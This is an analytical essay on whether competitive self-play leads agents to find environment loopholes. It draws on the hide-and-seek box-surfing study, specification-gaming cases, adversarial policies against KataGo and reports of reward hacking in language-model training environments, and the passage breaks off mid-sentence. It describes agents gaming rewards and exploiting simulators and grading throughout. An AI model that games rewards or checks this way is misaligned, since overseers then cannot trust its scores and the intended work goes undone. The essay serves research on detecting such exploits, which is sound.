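# Whether competitive self-play makes agents more likely to find environment loopholes

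## Self-play, autocurricula and the question of cause

In self-play, an artificial agent trains against copies of itself, its own past versions, or rivals that are also learning. The backgammon program TD-Gammon was an early success in the 1990s, and developers have since used self-play to build systems that beat professionals at Go, poker and the video game Dota 2. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) applied it to hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world, and reported in *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* that some of the winning strategies depended on flaws in the simulator.

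The hide-and-seek agents competed against opponents that adapted, but they also trained for hundreds of millions of games, so competition may not be why they found these flaws. Agents with no opponent have found simulator flaws too. It is not known whether the same amount of training, without an adapting opponent, would have turned up as many.

### How agents learn, alone and against each other

The agents in question learn by reinforcement learning, which Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, describe as repeated trial and error in pursuit of a numerical reward. An agent acts inside an environment, usually a simulator, which is a program that works out what follows from each action. The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into a choice of action, and in current systems the policy is a neural network. One complete play, from reset to end, is an episode.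 Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, write the quantity to maximize as the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The designer's intentions appear nowhere in that sum. Training strengthens whatever behaviour raises it, including behaviour that nobody thought of when writing the simulator.

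Developers now train language models in the same way. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, give the example of a code repository with a failing test suite. The model edits the code, an automatic grader runs the tests, and the training algorithm uses the score to update the model.

An opponent that follows a fixed script is just another part of the environment, like a wall or a ramp, but one that learns changes the environment as training goes on. The effect is strongest in a zero-sum game, where one side can gain only what the other loses. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a typical setup. OpenAI's agent played 80% of its training games against its own latest version and 20% against a pool of past versions. The system added the current agent to this pool every ten iterations. Past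 versions that kept losing came up less and less often.

*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) defines a curriculum as a sequence of challenges, where a challenge is any change that makes one policy more or less valuable relative to the alternatives. An autocurriculum is a sequence of challenges that learning agents create for one another by adapting. The paper gives the example of a solitary player who places black stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and a player who finds it has nothing left to learn. Adding a second player with white stones turns the game into Go, in which each player creates new challenges for the other by adapting.

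An autocurriculum is an arms race when each side's improvement creates pressure for a counterstrategy. In bicycle theft, for example, owners lock their bicycles with steel cables, and thieves start carrying bolt cutters. Owners switch to hardened U-locks, and thieves switch to battery-powered angle grinders. Lock makers respond with coatings that wear down the grinding disc. An angle grinder would also have cut the original cable, but thieves had little reason to carry one while a lighter tool was enough.

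Self-play doesn't guarantee an arms race in which agents keep improving. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, the learners can cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back. Leibo and colleagues warn that the same can happen in richer games if agents forget how to beat earlier strategies, which is one reason to keep old opponents in the training pool.

### More likely than what?

An environment loophole is a behaviour that the simulator or its software permits, that the designer did not intend, and that the agent can use to score. One example, collected in *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), is a simulated robot that had no opponent and was supposed to learn to walk, but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Krakovna and colleagues trace such cases to assumptions about the simulator's physics that the designer left unstated, often because the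 detail "simply never occurred to the designer".

The claim that self-play makes agents more likely to find loopholes is incomplete without a baseline. There are at least four kinds of training to compare, and the claim's meaning depends on which one is used as the baseline.

The simplest baseline is single-agent optimization on a fixed task, with nothing else in the environment learning. Most of the well-known loophole stories come from this setup or something close to it. If Baker and colleagues are right, the setup limits what an agent discovers because the task description bounds what it learns, leaving little room to improve once it has solved the task.

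A novelty reward removes that ceiling without adding an opponent. The developer rewards the agent for reaching new states or for being surprised, a technique researchers call intrinsic motivation. In *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), agents explored a complex 3D game out of curiosity, with no game score to optimize, so that testers could collect data on as much of it as possible. But a novelty reward can also stop an agent from exploring. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that was rewarded for new screens in *Pokémon Red* and stayed in the starting town beside some animated water and flowers, because the animation kept producing images it had not seen.

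The developer can also design the sequence of tasks by hand. This baseline deserves more attention because the challenges change, as they do in self-play, but no rival creates them. *SimHack* (2026) provides good evidence that the sequence matters by itself. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva trained language models, without an opponent, on programming problems with known loopholes in the grading, and varied only the order of the problems. Widespread cheating began earlier with an easy-first order than with many others. Four orders that they designed by hand, and picked with the help of a predictive model, delayed it by 96.6% on average relative to four standard ones.

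Self-play is the fourth kind of training. It differs from training on a fixed task in several ways at once, because the challenges change, they roughly keep pace with the agent's ability, and an adversary benefits from the agent's weaknesses. If self-play finds more loopholes than fixed-task training does, any of these differences could be the reason. Comparing self-play with novelty-rewarded training tests whether competition adds anything beyond encouraging exploration in general, and comparing it with a designed sequence of challenges tests whether the challenges have to come from a rival.

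An experiment on software agents shows how one might separate the effect of self-play from the effect of the challenges it generates. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), a single language model learns both to plant bugs in code and to repair them. The researchers also trained a variant that only repaired bugs, using valid bugs from earlier self-play runs. Full self-play did better, which they attribute to a task distribution that keeps evolving as the model learns. They measured software engineering skill rather than loophole-finding, but a similar experiment could test for loopholes. One could record the opponents from a self-play run that found a loophole, freeze them, and train a fresh agent against the recorded sequence. If the fresh agent found the same loophole about as often, this would suggest that the sequence of challenges led to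 the discovery, and that self-play contributed by generating that sequence.

### Three meanings of "more likely"

Even with the baseline settled, "more likely" can mean that a training run has a higher chance of finding at least one loophole, that an agent needs less experience to find its first, or, more loosely, that training turns up more distinct loopholes.

A training method can easily score higher on one of these measures and lower on another. In a hypothetical example, a developer trains agents in a simulated warehouse by two methods, with ten runs of 100 million episodes for each. With solo training, nine of the ten runs find a loophole, at about 60 million episodes, and it is always the same gap in the same wall. With self-play, only six runs find a loophole, but they do so at about 20 million episodes. By the end, each of the six has found two loopholes, and together they have found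 five different ones.

| | Solo training | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that find at least one loophole | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Median episodes to the first | 60 million | 20 million |
| Distinct loopholes over all runs | 1 | 5 |

Solo training is more likely to produce a loophole in any given run, while self-play finds more kinds of loophole and has a lower median number of episodes to the first find. However, solo training uses fewer episodes per find if the developer stops each run at its first find and every successful run takes exactly the median number of episodes. Under those assumptions, solo training uses 640 million episodes for nine finds, or about 71 million each. Self-play uses 520 million for six, or about 87 million each, because four of its runs find nothing and continue to the end.

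Something close to this has happened in practice. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) at the games company Electronic Arts trained agents to score against the computer-controlled goalie in a development version of an ice hockey game. They ran ordinary reinforcement learning 20 times from different random starting points. Every run ended in one of two scoring patterns, a snapshot from the left (nine runs) or a backhand from the right (eleven). They then trained agents one after another, and gave each new agent no reward for a goal if an earlier agent had scored with the same type of shot from within two metres of the same spot. Two such experiments found both original patterns and eight more. Ordinary training therefore did about as well as it could on the chance of finding a pattern per run, but badly on the number of distinct patterns found.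 The patterns exploited the goalie's behaviour and not the game's physics, so they are not environment loopholes in the strict sense, but the difference between the two measures applies to loopholes too. The goalie never learned, so the increase from two patterns to ten did not require an arms race.

Anyone comparing training methods must first decide what counts as finding a loophole. An agent may pass through a gap in a wall by chance once in a million episodes without its policy changing. Deng and colleagues use a strict criterion, the first training step at which at least half of the agent's attempts exploit the loophole. This onset marks when the exploit becomes common, which may be long after it first appears. It is also noisy. When they used five runs of a training recipe to estimate the median onset in five other runs of the same recipe, the estimate was off by about 24% on average.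 With only a handful of runs of each method, a difference of that size between self-play and a baseline would be very weak evidence of a real effect.

The comparison also depends on how experience is measured. In a two-player game where both sides share one policy, every episode supplies two agents' worth of experience. Counting episodes therefore inflates the rate at which self-play appears to find loopholes, a bias that counting each agent's steps avoids. Comparing whole runs is also misleading if their lengths differ, because a longer run has more chances to find a loophole, whatever the method.

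Counting distinct loopholes requires deciding when two of them are the same. If one agent squeezes through a wall by pushing a box and another does it by pushing a ramp, a single error in how the simulator handles contact may explain both. Software testers face the same problem in fuzzing, the practice of feeding a program random or abnormal inputs until it fails. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) found in experiments that common shortcuts for counting "unique crashes" greatly overstated the number of underlying bugs, and sometimes hid bugs by grouping them wrongly. It recommends counting distinct bugs, comparing the count with that of a baseline method under the same conditions, and plotting the count over time. In *UNIFUZZ*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2020) compared eight fuzzing tools on 20 real programs, with separate measures for the number of bugs, the speed of finding them and the stability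 of the results, among others. No tool did best on every program, and they concluded that a single measure could give a one-sided verdict. There is no obvious reason to expect training methods to be easier to compare.

The choice of measure matters because people will use the answer for different purposes. A developer choosing a training method wants to know, among other things, how much checking the environment will need, and checking takes a lot of work. Interviewees told Barber and Denain that the most important quality of a good environment was resistance to reward hacking, in which a model scores highly without doing the intended work. One founder of a company that builds environments said that checking for it takes "many many iterations". According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, the company was producing training environments faster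 than its systems could vet them by spring 2026. In April it froze changes to them for roughly a month, and during the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use. The faults ranged from reward hacking to broken tasks and misconfiguration, so the figure indicates the scale of the checking work but is not a count of environment loopholes.

A developer in that position can use the chance of finding a loophole per run to judge whether an unchecked environment is a tolerable risk. The amount of experience needed to find the first loophole helps the developer decide how long training can go on before someone should look at what the agents are doing. The number of distinct loopholes is the best guide to the total labour, since each one needs its own patch, a change to the environment or the reward that removes it. Fuchs and colleagues point out that with ordinary training the developer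 has to patch loopholes one at a time, because retraining will mostly find the agent's preferred exploit again until that exploit is fixed.

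## What the hide-and-seek experiment found

Baker and colleagues wanted to know whether competition under a very simple reward would lead agents to use tools, even though tool use itself was not rewarded. The agents did use tools, and they also exploited at least four features of the simulated world that the researchers had not planned. Because the study was not designed to investigate these loopholes, the published accounts describe them much less fully than the tool use.

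### The rules of the game

Two teams of one to three agents, the hiders and the seekers, play in a square arena simulated in MuJoCo, a physics engine common in robotics research. The arena has fixed walls and rooms, which the program lays out at random, and objects that agents can move. *SRL* (2023), a later project that partially replicated the experiment while testing a system for large-scale training, lists these objects as three to nine boxes and two ramps.

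An agent moves by applying a force to its own body and by turning. It can grab an object and pull it along. It can also lock an object in place so that only its own team can unlock it. It sees objects and agents that are in front of it and in plain view, and a distance sensor measures how far away the surrounding surfaces are.

An episode lasts 240 steps. During the first 96 (40%), the seekers cannot move and nobody earns a reward, which gives the hiders time to prepare. In each remaining step, the hiders receive +1 if all of them are hidden and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers receive the opposite. Agents also receive a penalty for going too far outside the play area. No part of the reward depends on touching a box or a ramp.

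Apart from that penalty, the game is zero-sum, so when either the hiders or the seekers improve, the other team has a reason to change.

### Six stages

The agents started from random networks, with no knowledge of boxes, ramps or hiding. They all shared one policy, though each acted on its own observations. Baker and colleagues describe six stages, each with a new strategy.

| Stage | Team that changes | New strategy | Total episodes |
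|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both | Running away and chasing | From the start |
| 2 | Hiders | Building forts from boxes and walls | About 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers | Using ramps to get over the walls | About 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders | Locking the ramps at the edge of the arena | About 110 million |
| 5 | Seekers | Surfing on boxes | About 380 million |
| 6 | Hiders | Locking the boxes | About 458 million |

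The figure for the last stage comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, which puts the start of surfing a little later, at almost 390 million games.

To make their first forts, the hiders moved boxes up against a wall or one another, then locked them so that the seekers could not shift them. It took the seekers about 75 million more episodes to learn to bring a ramp to the fort, climb it and jump in. About 10 million episodes later, the hiders began using the preparation phase to drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there before building the fort.

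According to Quanta Magazine, none of this surprised the researchers, and after the fourth stage they suspected that the agents had run out of new strategies. If they had stopped training then, nobody would have known about surfing. OpenAI wrote in its post on the experiment that the agents had found strategies "we did not know our environment supported". Bowen Baker, the lead researcher, told the news site *Inverse* in 2019 that surfing was probably the biggest surprise.

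The episode counts are specific to agents that learned everything from scratch. In *AgentGarten* (2026), researchers replayed a version of the game, with one hider and one seeker, using a pretrained AI model. The agents acted by writing short Python programs, and after every round of five games they added what they had learned to their notes. Hiders were building shelters by round 4 (about 20 games), and seekers were climbing ramps over walls by round 10 (about 50 games). The paper warns against treating the difference as an efficiency ratio, because the pretrained agents already knew about objects, tools and geometry. Even so, it suggests that much of the first 100 million episodes in the original experiment went into learning to move and handle objects, and that pressure from the other team does not in itself need millions of games to work.

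### How box surfing works

The boxes are too tall for an agent to climb without a ramp. By the fifth stage the ramps are locked at the edge of the arena, but a seeker can still walk up one. The seeker drags a loose box to a locked ramp, climbs the ramp, moves onto the box and grabs it. Then it applies the same force to its body that it would use to walk. The box moves with it, and the seeker rides across the arena to the fort, high enough to see over the walls.

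The simulator applies a movement force to an agent's body whether or not the agent is on the ground, and the agent doesn't have to push against anything. An agent standing on a box can therefore hold the box and carry it along. A person standing on a crate could not do this, because they would have to push backward on the crate with their feet to pull it forward, and the two forces would cancel. The researchers had not foreseen this result, whether or not it should be called a bug.

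The hiders responded by locking all the boxes, including the ones they did not need, before building their fort. Baker and colleagues note that the hiders' reward kept falling after they found this defence, probably because a team of one or two often runs out of time to lock everything. The loophole therefore still helped the seekers in some games even after the hiders had learned to counter it.

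### Which loopholes needed an arms race

OpenAI's post showed four surprising behaviours, which the trade site Packt Hub lists as box surfing, endless running, hiders removing ramps from the play area, and seekers launching themselves into the air from ramps. Only box surfing has a reported episode count. The order of the others has to be inferred from what the researchers said about earlier versions of the game and from when each trick would have become useful.

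The hiders first exploited the lack of a boundary around the arena in the initial builds. Dharna and colleagues recount that the hiders used their head start to grab a movable wall and run backward forever, keeping the wall between themselves and the seekers, and that they always won. To stop this, the researchers enclosed the arena and added a penalty for leaving it, but the behaviour was hard to eliminate completely. According to Packt Hub, hiders would in rare cases still run off with a box if there was no penalty, and Baker and colleagues saw hiders flee behind boxes in a simplified version of the game without walls.

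This loophole does not seem to have needed an arms race. Running away requires only a pursuer, a head start and something to hide behind, and it isn't a reply to any earlier counterstrategy. A seeker that followed a fixed script, such as always moving toward the nearest hider, would have given the hiders the same incentive. The hiders did need an opponent, since an agent with no pursuer has no reason to flee, but nothing suggests that the opponent had to learn.

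The episode also shows that a loophole can stop an arms race. If the hiders win every game, the seekers receive the same reward whatever they do, so they have no signal for learning a counterstrategy. The later stages appeared only after the researchers removed the loophole.

Ramp removal is harder to classify. Dharna and colleagues explain that the hiders pushed a ramp into a corner of the play area at just the right angle, and the physics engine let it pass through the wall. Hiders gained nothing by removing ramps until seekers began to use them, at around 100 million episodes, so training would not have reinforced the exploit if it had happened by accident before then. The exploit therefore probably depended on opponents that could use ramps, but not necessarily on opponents that kept learning, because a scripted seeker that climbed ramps would have made removal just as valuable.

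The hiders could also have learned to remove ramps much later. A surfer needs a ramp to get onto a box, so removing the ramps altogether defends against both surfing and climbing, while locking them at the edge of the arena defends only against climbing. If the hiders learned to remove ramps in response to surfing, this exploit had the longest history of strategy and counterstrategy behind it, whereas it needed much less if they learned it alongside ramp locking. The published accounts do not give the date needed to determine which happened.

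There is also no date for when seekers began launching themselves from ramps. A seeker that ran at a wall with a ramp at the right angle was thrown upward. Seekers that already took ramps to walls were well placed to stumble on this, which suggests that it followed ordinary ramp use. But the arena had fixed walls from the first episode, so a way of getting over walls might have been useful before the hiders built any forts. The seekers did not start using ramps until 75 million episodes after the first forts. This is only weak evidence that they did so because of the forts, since they also got a lot of practice during those episodes.

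Surfing is the best case for an arms race, because two earlier stages plausibly contributed to it. In the first, the seekers learned to climb by using ramps. This could have been a stepping stone, a skill learned for one purpose that makes a later discovery much more likely. In the second, ramp defence, the hiders locked the ramps far away. Taking a ramp to the fort had been simpler than riding a box there, but now the seekers needed another way to arrive with some height. The simulator had always permitted surfing, but the seekers took it up only after both stages.

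The timing complicates this explanation. Both conditions held by about 110 million episodes, but surfing didn't appear until about 380 million. During the 270 million episodes in between, or 71% of the training up to the discovery, neither team found a new strategy that the researchers counted as a stage. By comparison, the hiders responded within about 10 million episodes when the seekers started using ramps. A very long search under roughly constant pressure would explain the delay at least as well as a fast exchange of moves would. The pressure may have changed, since the hiders could have been building faster or tighter forts in the meantime, but the six stages would not show that.

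The earlier skills may also have been of limited help. The researchers tested whether agents trained in hide-and-seek would learn other tasks faster, and the gains were modest. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that could place objects precisely when building a shelter but could not use that skill in another context with only a little further training. The researchers thought the agents had learned skills in an entangled form that was difficult to adapt. If so, knowing how to climb a ramp into a fort may have helped agents only slightly in learning to climb a ramp onto a box.

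### The comparison with novelty-driven agents

Baker and colleagues did run one comparison without competition. They put agents in the same kind of arena and used intrinsic motivation, rewarding them for novelty and not for hiding or seeking. Most of these agents used count-based exploration, in which the program counts how often an agent has visited each state and pays more for the rare ones. In the usual form of the method, the bonus for reaching a state s is proportional to

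1 / √N(s)

where N(s) is the number of visits so far. The hundredth visit to a state earns a tenth of what the first visit earned.

The results depended heavily on what the designer chose to count as a state. When the state was just the boxes' positions on the floor, a single agent learned to navigate and moved the boxes a lot. Movement fell when the state also included the boxes' rotation and velocity. It was lower still, especially for boxes, when one to three agents were rewarded based on everything they could observe.

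A likely reason is that a more detailed state gives an agent easier ways to reach new states. Suppose the program divides the floor into 100 cells and tracks only which cell one box is in. There are 100 states, and the agent has to move the box to reach another one. If the program also tracks eight directions and ten speeds for the box, there are 8,000 states, and the agent can reach many of them by spinning the box on the spot. Tracking the agent's own cell as well raises the total to 800,000, and the agent can then collect bonuses by walking around without touching the box.

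The researchers also tried random network distillation because it was designed for complex observations. One neural network has fixed random weights, and a second learns to predict the first one's output for each observation. Predictions are poor for unfamiliar observations, so the prediction error serves as the novelty reward. With full observations, these agents did slightly better than the count-based ones.

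OpenAI describes the novelty-driven agents as moving objects "in a seemingly undirected fashion", while the competing agents built shelters. The researchers concluded that competition would be the more scalable way to produce skills that people would recognize as useful. That is reasonable given these results, but the conclusion is about useful skills, and people often would not recognize a loophole as useful.

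The researchers measured how far agents and boxes moved. These measurements cannot distinguish a box that an agent surfed from one that it dragged, and the researchers did not report whether any novelty-driven agent climbed onto a box or pushed a ramp through a wall. An undirected agent that spends its time shoving objects into corners might well run into flaws in the contact physics. Because nobody counted such exploits, the comparison does not show that competition leads agents to find more loopholes than novelty-seeking does.

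The choice of state would also affect which loopholes a novelty-driven agent was rewarded for repeating. An agent that earns a bonus for new box positions would be rewarded for pushing a box through the outer wall, because every position outside the arena is new. The same agent would gain nothing from surfing, because a box passes through the same positions whether the agent rides it or drags it. A reward that included the agent's height would favour surfing, at least until surfing was no longer novel. A fair test would therefore need to use several novelty rewards and record the loopholes found with each.

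The two sets of agents differed in other ways too. At the start of each episode, the researchers placed the novelty-driven agents and their objects in one quarter of the arena to leave something to explore, whereas in hide-and-seek the agents and objects started scattered throughout. Some of the novelty-driven agents were alone, and none had a goal involving forts or lines of sight. Because of these differences, even a complete list of the loopholes the novelty-driven agents found would not isolate the effect of having an opponent that learns.

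### What the design leaves open

To isolate the effect of a learning opponent, the experiment would have needed agents with the seekers' goal and no such opponent. To test box surfing this way, the designer could easily put a closed fort in the middle of the arena with a target inside, lock both ramps at the edge, leave some boxes loose and reward an agent for getting the target in view. If agents learned to surf there after a similar amount of experience, a learning opponent would not be necessary for the discovery. But the designer would have supplied the situation that the hiders created in the original experiment, so the result would not show how often agents training alone reach such situations without help. If the agents never surfed, the case that the arms race led to surfing would be much stronger than it is now.

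The published results also lack a systematic count of loopholes. The researchers tracked how far boxes and ramps moved and whether agents had locked them. These measurements show when a team changed how it handled objects, but they would not reveal an agent that slipped through a wall or gained speed from a collision. The four listed behaviours are the ones the researchers noticed and thought worth showing. Surfing is the only one with a published figure for how many runs produced it or how long it took. The results therefore allow an estimate for only one meaning of "more likely", the experience needed to find a first loophole, and only for surfing.

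The main result is an average over only three training runs with different random starting points. Even if all three runs found surfing, the chance of finding it in any one run could be well below 100%. A method that succeeds 37% of the time will succeed three times in a row about once in 20 attempts (0.37³ ≈ 0.05), so three successes out of three cannot rule out a true rate of around 37% at the usual 95% confidence level. Baker and colleagues mention that agents with separate policies also went through all six stages, though they needed more experience, which gives the result some further support. When the researchers varied the batch size and the randomness of the arena, some variants stopped at earlier stages.

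Outside replication is even more limited. *SRL* describes four stages of the game, ending with the hiders locking the ramps, which supports the first part of the sequence. It is little evidence for or against surfing, because the project was about training speed and the first four stages take less than a third as many episodes as surfing did.

Computing time is less of an obstacle to the missing comparisons than it was in 2019. According to Benson, the original training involved nearly 500 million games over five days, with around 4,000 running in parallel. *An Extensible, Data-Oriented Architecture for High-Performance, Many-World Simulation* (Shacklett, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 2023) describes a version of the environment that runs at more than 1.9 million steps per second on a single graphics processor. At that speed, simulating all 458 million episodes, or about 110 billion steps, would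 take around 16 hours. Training the networks would take more time, perhaps a lot more, and the comparison would be meaningful only if the new version reproduced the old one's physical quirks. If the three team sizes are equally common, a game of hide-and-seek has four agents on average, so an agent training alone would need about four times as many episodes to get the same number of agent steps.

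## What counts as an environment loophole

An agent finds an environment loophole when it scores in a way nobody planned by exploiting the simulated world or the software around it. Exploiting the reward or an opponent doesn't count. People often call all of these loopholes, though, and the choice of definition affects which training method seems to find more.

### Telling the targets apart

To identify the target, one can imagine changing a single thing about the setup and ask whether the behaviour would stop paying.

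| Target | The behaviour would stop paying if... | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | the reward measured what the designer wanted | A racing boat circles to collect points and never finishes |
| Simulated world | the world worked the way the designer believed it did | Hiders push a ramp through a solid wall |
| Surrounding software | someone rebuilt the same game with different code | A team leaves the area that the training software controls |
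| Opponent | a different, competent opponent took over | A goalkeeper lies on the ground, which confuses one particular kicker |

The boat comes from the game *CoastRunners*. Dharna and colleagues recount that the agent earned points for hitting targets along the course, and found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It scored 20% more than human players on average. The boat and the targets worked as intended, so this is a reward loophole. Circling would have earned nothing if the reward had been for finishing ahead of the other boats.

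A quicker test is whether the designer would repair the environment or the reward. Dharna and colleagues partly rely on this test. They write that the hiders who ran away forever could have gone in their section on rewards, but they put them with the environmental exploits because the researchers had changed both the reward and the environment. But designers may choose a repair for convenience. A wall around the arena and a penalty for leaving it both discourage running away, so the same behaviour could be classified differently depending on which was easier to program.

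A more reliable test is what the designer got wrong. The hide-and-seek game rewarded hiders for staying out of sight, and they did so by running away. The researchers had overlooked that the arena had no edge, so running away was an environment loophole.

Krakovna and colleagues do not need to distinguish flaws in the environment from flaws in the reward, because they treat the choice of environment as part of the task specification, along with the reward. The distinction matters here because competition could make agents search the simulated world harder without making the reward less accurate.

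### Box surfing and the corner trap

Dharna and colleagues call box surfing a bug in the physics simulator. Baker and colleagues trace it to the movement force, which agents can apply without being on the ground. The two descriptions suggest different repairs. If the physics engine calculated the force's effects correctly, a more accurate engine would still have let the seekers surf. Allowing the force only when an agent touches the ground would have stopped them.

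The ramps that went through walls are different, because OpenAI attributed those to the way the engine handles contact between objects. Baker and colleagues make a similar distinction when they discuss their results. They list surfing as an inaccuracy in the design of the environment and mention inaccuracies in the physics simulation separately.

Surfing is best classified as an environment loophole that came from the design of the agents' actions, probably not from a bug in the engine. It also counts as unmodeled physics, since nobody could ride a crate this way in reality.

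A seeker can ride a box whoever the hiders are, and the hiders' behaviour only determines whether riding it is useful. Surfing fails against hiders who lock every box, but under the opponent test this doesn't show that it only exploits careless hiders.

The food-protection game, a variant of hide-and-seek that Baker and colleagues describe in an appendix, is harder to classify. Three hiders guard 50 food pellets scattered over the middle of a walled arena that contains seven long boxes. The two seekers each receive +3 when either of them collects a pellet, and the hiders receive the opposite reward. In each 200-step episode, the seekers cannot move for the first 100 steps and the hiders cannot move for the last 60. The researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort around as much of the food as possible.

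After about 70 billion samples of training, the hiders had started using the preparation phase to find the seekers, push them into a corner and wall them in with boxes. Two hiders pushed while the third followed at a distance, then fetched a box without blocking the others' way out. Baker and colleagues wrote that the behaviour was "completely surprising to us".

They also changed the penalty for hiders who went too close to the outer wall, which normally applied only after the preparation phase. When they removed it, the trap appeared after half as much training, and one hider stayed in the corner with the seekers. When they applied it throughout, the trap took twice as much training to appear, and the hiders learned to stay near the middle and push the seekers with a long box.

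The trap doesn't require faulty physics, since a person can push someone who is standing still. Whether it is an environment loophole depends on what the researchers meant by immobilizing the seekers. If they meant the seekers to stay in place until the preparation phase ended, the simulator allowed something they wanted to rule out. The trap is good play if they meant only that the seekers could not act. One could even call it a reward loophole, because the researchers wanted large forts but rewarded the hiders for uneaten food.

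Baker and colleagues present the trap as further evidence that self-play can produce complex behaviour, and do not describe it as a flaw. This suggests reading "did not intend" in the definition of an environment loophole as "would have ruled out if they had thought of it". The trap probably does not count as a loophole on that reading.

The trap is also weak evidence for an arms race. Seekers cannot resist while the hiders are pushing them, whatever they have learned, so trapping them would also have been worthwhile if they had been scripted to go for the food. The seekers' learning may have influenced the trap's details, since the hiders eventually used two boxes to stop them from escaping.

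### Exploits of the surrounding software

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a set of small battles in the strategy game *StarCraft II*, in which each learning agent controls one unit of an army. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers involved, told Dharna and colleagues about early experiments in which rising rewards suggested that training was going well. When the researchers looked at the battles, they found that the agents had learned to run out of the area where the training software controlled them. Control then passed to the game's built-in AI, which was fairly good at fighting.

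This exploit targeted the connection between the training software and the game. The researchers fixed it by changing the boundary so that the built-in AI no longer took over. Dharna and colleagues say that if the researchers had penalized the agents instead, they would have classified the behaviour as reward hacking. But the researchers' mistake would have been the same either way. They did want the agents' side to win, but had overlooked who would be in control outside the boundary.

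The same benchmark also produced a clear reward loophole. In another version, agents earned a reward for damaging an enemy's health or shields. Some enemies regenerate their shields, so instead of finishing them off, the agents let the shields recover and damaged them again. The flaw was in the reward for damage, since shield regeneration is an intended part of *StarCraft II*. Neither exploit depended on an enemy that learned. Agents could have earned just as much reward from a scripted enemy with shields, and the built-in AI would have taken over regardless of the enemy.

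An older case is on the border between exploiting the software and exploiting the opponent. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a 1997 contest in a graduate AI class at the University of Texas at Austin, where students submitted programs that played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. One entry was a neural network trained by simulated evolution, which repeatedly copies the best-scoring networks with random changes. The network could choose squares extremely far from the centre, and evolution favoured networks that did so right away. Rival programs enlarged their stored copy of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match.

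Suppose a rival program stores every square in a rectangle around all the stones played so far. A stone a million squares away in both directions requires a rectangle of 10¹² squares. At one byte per square, that is a terabyte, far more memory than an ordinary computer had in 1997. A program that stored only the occupied squares would have added just one position, so the distant stone would have been a wasted turn.

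The distant move was therefore an opponent exploit under the opponent test, although many opponents shared the weakness. The rules of the game allowed the move, and the failure was in the rivals' code. The move could arguably still be called an environment loophole, because the rivals' programs were part of the software in which the network had to score, and the contest counted a crash as a defeat. Lehman and colleagues group it with cases in which evolution exposed software bugs. A comparison of training methods could reasonably use either classification if it applied the same one to every method.

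Lehman and colleagues describe most of the rivals as typical search-based programs, which chose moves by looking ahead through possible continuations, and give no sign that any of them learned or adapted. The case shows that an opponent can create an opportunity for an exploit without an arms race.

### Beating an opponent with legal moves

An adversarial policy is trained specifically to beat one opponent, usually called the victim. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained such policies in simulated wrestling and football games. These games use the same physics engine as hide-and-seek, but the policies did not rely on flaws in it to win.

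The victims had trained by self-play for at least 680 million time steps. The researchers froze each victim's policy and trained an adversary against it for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to get past a blocker and reach a finish line. An ordinary blocker won 47% of games, while the adversary won 86% without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner played badly when it observed them.

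Gleave and colleagues tested this explanation by hiding the blocker's position from the runner. This raised the runner's losses against an ordinary blocker from 47% to 78%, but the runner won 99% of games against the adversary. Lying on the ground had therefore worked only because of how this runner responded to what it saw, which makes it a clear opponent exploit.

Because the victim was frozen, the adversary's training was a form of single-agent optimization. In the two-player game, a function T gives the probabilities of what happens next from the current state s, the adversary's action a and the victim's action v. If the victim follows a fixed policy π, the adversary faces

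T′(s, a) = T(s, a, v), with v drawn from π(s)

For the adversary, a weakness in the victim is then mathematically the same as a quirk of the environment. The designer distinguishes them by treating the opponent as replaceable and the rules as fixed.

Go provides stronger evidence, because its programs play far better than people. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. The adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly treats as safe, and then captures the ring. It won 97% of games against KataGo at a setting the researchers estimated to be much stronger than the best human players, although it loses to human amateurs.

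If the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats strong humans, and weak humans beat the adversary, Wang and colleagues infer that the adversary is exploiting a specific weakness and has not simply become good at Go. Without further training, the adversary also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, so the weakness is not confined to KataGo. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The result of the opponent test can therefore depend on which replacement opponent is used, and a careful study would try several.

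The researchers' first attack on KataGo comes closer to being an environment loophole, because it depended on the scoring rules. It tricked KataGo into passing too early and then passed as well, which ended the game. The rules gave KataGo no points for a region that contained even a few of the adversary's stones, although human players would normally agree to remove stones that could not survive. Changing the scoring would have stopped this attack, but the researchers also stopped it by preventing KataGo from passing until it could no longer affect the result. The attack then lost all 1,000 test games. KataGo had trained under the same scoring rules, so passing early was its own mistake and the attack was an opponent exploit.

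Defending an opponent against such attacks is harder than stopping one known attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences and found that newly trained adversaries could beat all of them:

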